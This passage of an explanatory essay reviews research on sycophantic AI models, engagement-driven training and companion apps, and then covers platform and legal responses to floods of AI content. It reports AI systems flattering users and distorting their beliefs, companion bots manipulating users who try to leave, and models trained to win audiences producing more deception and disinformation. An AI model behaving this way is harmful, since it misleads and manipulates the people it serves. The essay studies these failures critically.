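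Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the model for similar questions. Some called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. Telling people that a reply came from an AI model made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

For real conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Some of those participants may have been right not to apologize, since nobody knew who had been at fault. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, which avoid this problem because Reddit readers had blamed the person in each one.

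Cheng and colleagues also left a neutral reply out of the experiments because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of an AI that agrees with the effect of one that disapproves, and the disapproving AI may have persuaded some people to apologize. The measures of return also record only intentions, which people stated after a single exchange.

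Anthropic looked for similar problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It used Claude to rate each conversation's potential for "disempowerment", meaning that it could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, if someone worried about vague symptoms and Claude confirmed a rare disease without caveats, the potential for a distorted belief was rated severe.

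Anthropic separately analysed conversations that users had rated. The last column of the table covers those where users seemed to have adopted the distorted belief or judgement, or acted on the advice.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate once it seemed to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | above average | still favourable |
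| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | above average | below average |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Some potential for disempowerment appeared in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in almost none about software.

These rates measure risk rather than confirmed harm, because Anthropic saw the conversations but not what happened afterwards. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and the study covers only one company's consumer product. Still, the ratings support the experiments by Cheng and colleagues with evidence from ordinary use, where people had their own reasons for asking.

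The last column also bears on OpenAI's proposal, after the GPT-4o episode, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Asking users for a rating a week later would catch many bad messages to a former partner, since some users regretted theirs at once. It would help less with someone who had come to believe a conspiracy theory, because that person was still pleased with the conversation. A later rating measures benefit better than an immediate one only if the advice hasn't impaired the person's judgement.

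### How much raters' taste explains

One common explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from the ratings of people who like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three public datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted between models, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose between replies.

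An AI grader judged how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
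| Gap when the user made an invalid moral claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, conclude that raters prefer agreement only weakly, and often most strongly where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. The last row also shows that the answer depends heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

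But even a weak preference for agreeable replies may not be safe to train on. Leaving out ties, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% that produced 98% flattery in the example above. Real pairs differ in many other ways, so training on them would have a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the datasets, so they can't say how much smaller. They also note that a model could learn to agree in general from examples in which the user was right.

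Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the criteria favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised it and another copy with a judge that favoured its opposite.

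After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to about 3, and was still growing. The effect is small, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 random values, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant description of a good reply can introduce sycophancy without any user approving a reply, but not how often this happens in practice.

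Training a model to sound friendly can have the same result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in this style, then asked them factual and medical questions.

The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so a developer who relied on those tests might not have noticed a problem.

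Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the result. Their explanation is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns a warm style from human text learns this habit too. The training didn't use ratings, clicks or return visits.

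### Profiles and memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to each new conversation. An assistant can use these facts to skip explanations a user doesn't need, but it can also use them to infer what the user would like to hear.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. Each message came from an invented person, and in some runs the model first saw a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the match between profile and user seems to matter more than the extra text.

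All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A developer can evidently build a model that is given a user's profile and still disagrees with them almost as often as it would without one. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. When the conversation covered unrelated science and mathematics, the total increase over no personalization was only 2.4 points.

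The profiles and messages were artificial, and the researchers placed a complete profile right before a question designed to elicit sycophancy. Real memories are less complete, and most questions are less likely to elicit it. OpenAI reported in its account of the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Training models to win an audience

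Businesses also use language models to write messages that compete for customers, voters and followers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win such competitions. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In the version in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked for harmful content in messages the model wrote before and after training, on about 1,000 new items per task.

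| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
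| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose by 40%, or about four more pitches per thousand. The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

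El and Zou interpret their results as showing that competitive success comes with a loss of alignment, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation than before. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

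Real people partly shared the simulated customers' taste. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. That supports using the simulation as a guide to what persuades people, at least for sales. Unlike customers in a real market, though, the simulated customers could not return a disappointing product or leave a bad review.

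### Three causes that look alike

Readers cannot tell from a flattering reply alone whether a company wanted to keep the user online, trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings, or gave people what they asked for.

The case that developers deliberately pursue engagement is strongest for companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. In more than a third of the replies from five of the apps, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by hinting that it had been about to share a secret or by acting hurt. The sixth app, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

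De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with American adults. The most effective of these replies kept people chatting up to 14 times as much after they had said goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the replies also made them more inclined to quit the app for good. Engagement is plainly a poor proxy for benefit here, because the person had just said they wanted to leave. But the study doesn't establish what the companies intended. A model could also have learned these replies from romantic fiction, or from users who rewarded them.

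Training on user approval is a more likely cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy than a plan to make people stay. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unflattering explanation, though public complaints had also put pressure on the company to withdraw it, so the withdrawal is only moderate evidence of good intentions. But a company that trains on approval can make its product more engaging without intending to, since people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues both preferred the sycophantic model and wanted to return to it.

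Users' preferences can also lead a model to agree with them during a conversation, without further training. Anthropic found that people in potentially disempowering conversations often asked for a verdict or a ready-made message and accepted it with little resistance. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages when the writer seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the writer seemed open to it. Removing thumbs ratings from training wouldn't stop people from asking for agreement or switching to an assistant that provides it.

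### Whether return visits enter training

At least one company, Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has used engagement data in this way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This method is best-of-n selection, so the engagement data trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

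There is much less public evidence for the large general assistants. The only user data OpenAI named as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update were thumbs ratings. However, it said that it considers "usage patterns" among the results of A/B tests before a release. Data on how much people use a model can therefore influence which version OpenAI releases, even if OpenAI never trains on them.

Using return visits to decide which model to release is still a form of selection, though a much weaker one than training. It chooses between a few finished models, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model in response to a very large number of scored replies. But these choices can add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if return visits had decided between otherwise equal versions each time, the model would have drifted towards whatever brings people back.

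OpenAI's later promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits. OpenAI also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure this. It could use surveys, but a count of returning users would be cheaper and easier to collect. That count would distinguish an assistant people find useful from one that merely draws out each conversation, but it would be much less help in distinguishing a useful one from one that tells people they are right.

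### What developers say their models should do

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out. The policy had little effect because, before the release, OpenAI did not test whether the model followed it. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. These promises address the failure more directly than rewording the policy would.

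OpenAI has since rewritten the policy as well. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, bases it on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to the opposite of what Anthropic calls disempowerment, and an assistant can't achieve it just by pleasing people.

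The new version also covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants. The tests with user profiles suggest that this is hard to get right, because the information that helps a model serve people also helps it agree with them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that models can follow users' preferences more closely. This could make models less accurate for users who prefer a warm style, since Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of the same loss of accuracy when they merely instructed a model to be warmer.

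In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases. A hard case might be someone who has thought carefully about leaving a partner and asks for help with the message. Refusing could disrespect that person's agency as much as writing it without asking any questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of how ChatGPT behaves.

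Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Yet in conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether people had begun to ask more personal questions, different people were leaving ratings, or something else had changed. It considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient to prevent disempowerment, because many of these users handed decisions to Claude without being prompted to. Its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss someone who asks a reasonable question every evening and gradually stops making decisions alone.

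## Measures that could keep cheap supply aimed at user benefit

OpenAI can test an assistant for sycophancy before releasing it, but no shop could test 300,000 new e-books a month as thoroughly. Shops, conferences and social platforms have instead tried limiting submissions, labelling or removing some of them, and changing what they pay for and recommend. Users can also get help choosing, and courts can make some designs more expensive.

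### Limits on submissions

A submission limit reduces the number of unchecked articles that the publisher with a budget of 1,000 gives up for each checked one. Without a limit, each checked article costs as much as 101 unchecked ones. If a shop accepts only ten articles from each publisher, a checked article replaces just one unchecked article.

A submission fee works in a similar way. If writing costs *w*, checking costs *k* and the shop charges a fee of *f* per article, a checked article costs as much as

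1 + *k*/(*w* + *f*)

unchecked ones. With *w* at 1 and *k* at 100, a fee of 99 brings this ratio down to 2, its level before AI. The fee acts like the shipping charge on Washington apples, but it would also shut out people who can't afford it. Limits and fees alike stop some of the unpromising works that would have become hits.

Amazon has repeatedly tightened its limit on new titles. In 2023 it allowed three a day, according to Publishers Weekly, or 21 a week. It later allowed ten a week, and since 21 September 2026 it has allowed two a week in each format (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). The man who was trying to add ten ChatGPT-written books a week would have to add far fewer or open more accounts. But about 35,000 accounts publishing two e-books a week could still supply all 300,000 a month. The limit also delays authors who are not flooding the store, since releasing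 a backlist of 30 novels would now take 15 weeks.

Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book shop, turns down 45% of the titles people try to upload. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, says this leaves staff more time for human authors. Unlike a limit on the number of uploads, rejection can take account of what is in a book. On the stock-image platform that reviews every submission, average quality also rose after it admitted AI images. Review takes staff time, though, and more of it as submissions increase.

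Academic conferences and arXiv have set limits too, with no obvious effect on the totals so far:

| | Limit | Submissions before | Submissions under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month per submitter | 40,363 (September 2026) | 42,152 (October 2026) |
| STOC, a theoretical computer science conference | 5 per author | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) |
| ICLR, an AI conference | 20 per author, with a stricter rule for newcomers | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) |

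arXiv introduced its limit on 1 October as a stopgap. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that submissions had doubled in two years and that September's had produced almost 9,000 support tickets. October then set another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%, and one month is too short to judge the policy. An easy way round it already exists. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. A team of five could post ten papers a month.

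Per-person submission limits restrain a few very prolific people, but much of the growth can come from everyone else. If 1,000 researchers each go from submitting one paper to two, the total doubles and nobody reaches a limit of five. ICLR says fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in the year before its limit.

ICLR's stricter rule addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly. Each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Some were excellent, however, and the rule gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified researcher who didn't contribute to the work. ICLR acknowledges this risk and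 asks people to report such offers.

### Proof that the authors understand

AI has made writing a weaker sign of an author's care, so another approach is to ask for something that careless authors still find hard, such as the talk that the organisers of STOC 2027 ask for.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* identifies the problem as papers that solve important questions but that their own authors may not understand. STOC now requires a video with each submission in which an author explains the research problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a weak paper can harm its authors' reputations even if the conference rejects it. Both authors and reviewers are allowed to use AI.

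Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes, with the speaker visible. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Watching a 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 papers would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, and reviewers can focus on papers that look suspicious. Preparing a talk takes authors much longer if they first have to learn what their paper proves. But an author could read out an AI-written explanation, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

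STOC listed the 1,665 papers in early November, before the videos were due, so the figure doesn't show how many authors the video requirement put off. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences had grown by 50% and 66%. Nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without its rules, so the doubling doesn't show that the rules failed. The rules may also improve the papers without reducing their number, because authors who must post each paper publicly before the deadline may be less likely to submit a hurried draft.

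The video tests understanding, not the value of the result. Someone who got a proof from an AI system and didn't understand it might still have a correct and important theorem. Excluding the theorem makes sense for a meeting where people come to learn from each other's talks, but much less sense for an archive of computer-checked proofs.

### Removal, labels and disclosure

Platforms that accept almost every upload can still remove spam or stop recommending it. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. It also announced a filter to stop recommending tracks from spammers, and support for song credits that state how artists used AI. The filter targets behaviour such as mass uploads and duplicate tracks, so it can catch spam without detecting whether AI made it.

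*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists similar steps by social media companies. Snapchat said it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed. Pinterest lets people reduce the amount of AI content they see, and LinkedIn lets them report comments as AI slop. YouTube limits what creators can earn from AI copies of other people's work. Hutchinson notes that the same companies still encourage people to use AI.

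LinkedIn's reports at least come from people who have read the comment, but those people can mistake stiff writing for AI writing or report a comment because they disagree with it. Automatic detectors have become more reliable for ordinary text. NeurIPS, another AI conference, found that 273 of the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers got the highest possible score from Pangram's detector. That score means AI text appears throughout a paper, though AI may not have written all of it. Audits put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean it wrongly flagged at most about one of the 969 papers.

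At the same error rate, a shop would wrongly flag about 140 of the roughly 140,000 human-written e-books published each month. That might be acceptable for a label the author can appeal, but less so for automatic removal. Even a perfect detector wouldn't measure a book's quality.

Some organisations no longer require people to disclose every use of AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes research, has stopped requiring authors to disclose that AI helped with the writing. According to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), authors must still disclose AI used in the research itself, such as to produce data or analysis, and they remain responsible for the whole paper. The policy focuses disclosure on uses that could affect whether the conclusions are right.

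Platforms that require creators to disclose AI use also have to give them a reason to be honest. Suppose a video earns 100 without an AI label and 80 with one, because viewers avoid labelled videos. A creator who hides the use of AI earns 20 more but risks a loss if the platform finds out. Honesty pays only if the chance of detection multiplied by that loss exceeds 20. With an 80% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than 25, and with a 20% chance, more than 100.

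*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* models a platform that either relies on its AI detector alone or also requires creators to label AI work. Creators in the model have different costs and benefits from using AI. Requiring labels is best for the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages AI use and doesn't improve content. If it is very good, labels put viewers off works they would have enjoyed. As AI improves, the platform's best policy therefore moves from strict enforcement to partial screening, and then to no screening.

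Creators as a group earn less under mandatory disclosure, even when it raises the platform's profit. The model also assumes that better works get more engagement, so it can't show whether labels protect people from gaming. Viewers might still want to know who made something just for the sake of knowing, but that may not protect them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling advice as AI-written didn't reduce its influence.

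### Payment for what is undersupplied

Payment rules can reduce the reward for volume without anyone having to identify AI content. Since 2024, Spotify has paid royalties on a track only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous year. Someone who uploads 10,000 tracks with 50 plays each earns nothing from them. But a little-known musician also earns nothing from a track with 900 genuine plays, and a fraudster can still use bots to reach the threshold.

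Platforms can also pay extra for types of work that AI leaves scarce. In the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, each creator either makes a work of their own type at a cost or gets a random one from AI for free. The AI's mix of types differs from what the audience wants. If *p* is the share of the audience that wants some type and *q* is that type's share of the content, a work of that type earns in proportion to

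(*p*/*q*)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Works therefore earn more when their type is scarce relative to its audience. Total engagement is highest when the mix of content exactly matches the audience.

For example, suppose half of readers want romances and half want westerns, half of writers specialize in each, and AI produces romances 90% of the time. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and that writing by hand costs 45% of what an average work would earn if the mix of books matched what readers want. In equilibrium, 40% of the western writers work by hand and everyone else uses AI. Westerns make up 28% of the books, and engagement is 2.6% below its maximum.

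In this model, imperfect AI distorts the mix whenever human work costs more. If westerns reached 50%, they would earn no more than romances, so nobody would pay the cost of writing one by hand. The distortion can be small, and here the writers who stay with westerns prevent most of the harm. If everyone used AI, engagement would be about 11% below its maximum.

Paying a bonus for every western would help without a detector, because a person who writes westerns would get it for every book and someone who uses AI would get it for only one in ten. In the example, a bonus of about half of an average work's earnings would bring westerns up to 50%. But if the platform keeps 40% of revenue, the bonus would cost it about 38% of its income and raise engagement by less than 3%. The paper shows that compensation can increase profit in other cases, so a platform may have a reason to pay some bonus, though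 not necessarily enough to give readers the best mix.

The model's weakest assumption is that AI users can't control what they get. They can, for example, ask a chatbot for a western. The assumption is more plausible for subtler qualities, such as an unusual sense of humour. AI stock images do cluster into a few types, which suggests that some distortion occurs. The model also counts "likes" and assumes that AI and human works of the same type are equally good. A bonus based on the model would improve variety but not accuracy or honesty.

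### Ranking by what users value on reflection

In the earlier illustration of ranking, giving users' later judgements as much weight as engagement was enough to remove the harm. Some platforms already collect such judgements. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explained in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Since few people answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

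In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Poruz Khambatta and colleagues built two recommenders and compared them in an experiment with 6,488 participants. One aimed at what people actually prefer, and the other at what they ideally want to prefer. The second recommender got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent. They were also more willing to pay for the service and to use it again, which is encouraging for companies that charge a subscription. But the experiment was short and wasn't run on a real platform, and all its measures of benefit were self-reported.

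Evidence from real feeds is more mixed. Smitha Milli and colleagues, who collected the Twitter survey that Immorlica and colleagues later used, found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents than a chronological feed did. People did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but so did the number of posts from political opponents, because people often said they didn't want those. They did this only in their analysis, so they couldn't observe how users or creators would have responded over time.

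Turning off engagement ranking is a poor substitute. In a field experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change. A chronological feed also gives more exposure to accounts that post more often, which is a serious weakness when AI can post all day.

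Facebook's experience shows how a platform can adopt a good aim and still end up measuring engagement. In 2018 it changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it measured partly by comments and reshares. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that company researchers had found the change rewarded angry posts. Asking users directly avoids that mistake, but once survey answers affect income, creators have a reason to ask for five stars or to make videos that feel more useful than they are.

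A platform funded by advertising also has to accept less engagement at first in return for a financial benefit that may come much later or never.

### Agents that filter and shop for users

Users could have AI agents look for good books without waiting for platforms to change their rankings. In the model of draws, a reader had to sample about 27 new books to find one as good as the old 100th-best, but an AI agent could sample thousands. If the agent could recognise what its user would value, it could rank the books by quality even in a shop that ranks them by engagement.

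Outside filters already work on a small scale on social media. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that used a language model to reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or democratic norms made their feelings towards the other party warmer by about two points on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers chose what to filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose good filters themselves.

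AI that helps people shop can also change what sellers charge. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform sells two of them, and without AI its customers compare only those two. They focus too much on price or quality, whichever differs more noticeably. An AI *assistant* knows each buyer's tastes and recommends the two best of all three products, while an AI *agent* picks the best one itself.

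Prices can rise because each seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose 60 demanding buyers would pay up to 50 for the middle product and 40 thrifty ones would pay up to 25. The seller earns 3,000 by charging 50, but only 2,500 by charging 25 and selling to everyone. An assistant that shows the product to both groups therefore doesn't make the seller cut its price, and the maker of the best product faces less pressure to cut its own. In the model, this can raise both prices on a platform that sells the high- and middle-quality products, but the assistant lowers both prices on a platform that sells the high- and low-quality products.

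An agent can also raise prices by giving quality its full weight. People distracted by price tend to undervalue quality, which forces sellers of better products to charge less. When an agent chooses for the buyer, those sellers can charge more if the cheap alternative is a weak enough substitute.

Guo and colleagues also find that an accurate assistant can leave some buyers worse off even when prices fall. Suppose a buyer used to pay 60 for a coffee machine worth 100 to them, a gain of 40, when the only alternative was much worse. An assistant now shows them the same machine at 55 and another, worth 78 to them, at 40. The assistant ranks the first machine higher because it offers a gain of 45, against 38 for the other. But the two are similar enough for the price difference to stand out, so the buyer takes the cheaper one and gains 38, which is 2 less than before. An agent that chose for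 the buyer would avoid this mistake.

Consumers as a whole gain in some of these cases and lose in others, and the design that earns the platform most isn't always the one that serves them best. The model also makes optimistic assumptions about AI, namely that the assistant knows what people want and takes no money from sellers. A real agent might favour a hotel that pays commission, and Guo and colleagues note that retailers already change their websites to appear in AI recommendations. Sellers can then game the agent's choices as they do other rankings.

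### Law on addictive design

Legal action can raise the cost of gaming. In the United States, federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so many plaintiffs have sued over product design instead.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was about child safety and misleading the public, issues that overlap only partly with addictive design.

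Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award in about eleven minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to the thousands of similar claims than as a financial penalty. Because it concerns one person's case, it is weak evidence of how many users such designs harm.

The European Union relies more on regulators. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and suggested that TikTok might have to disable some of these features and add effective breaks. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, large enough to affect what a company builds. In 2025, the Commission also consulted on a Digital Fairness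 Act that would address addictive and manipulative design across consumer services.

Removing autoplay might make a feed less likely to keep people watching on impulse. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this shortens visits but makes them more beneficial to users. It might also have a drawback, because in the creators' game, making it harder to manipulate engagement also lowered quality.

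Rules about particular features are also easier to enforce than to keep up to date. A regulator can check whether a feed scrolls forever, but would have more trouble deciding whether a chatbot's follow-up question helps the user or only prolongs the conversation.

### Whether competition and user choice are enough

All these measures have drawbacks, and they may be unnecessary if people avoid what doesn't benefit them. The best evidence for this comes from books, where readers mostly pass over AI-generated books and established authors publish as much as before. Employers on Freelancer.com responded to AI-written applications by relying more on workers' records. Most platforms that now restrict AI content weren't legally required to, and probably did so because their users or advertisers had complained.

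Competition works this way only if users can tell soon enough whether something was good for them. A reader can abandon a dull novel after ten pages, but a patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong. Users must also be able to leave without losing much, as they can with an image generator but much less easily with TikTok.

Publishers have little to fear from bad reviews if they can open a new account after getting them. Naming authors and limiting accounts per publisher can therefore make competition work better, because reputations stay with the people who earned them. But if people trust only established names, good newcomers can't prove themselves, and the benefit of cheaper entry is lost.

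Finally, sellers have to profit from serving people better. In the creators' game, more competition didn't help users when content was ranked by engagement, because creators competed for the ranking. In the model by Qian and colleagues, stronger price competition even reduced investment in quality. User choice is a persuasive defence of the market for novels, where most of these conditions hold fairly well. It is a much weaker defence of free medical advice or a teenager's video feed, where the user can't easily judge the benefit and somebody else pays.
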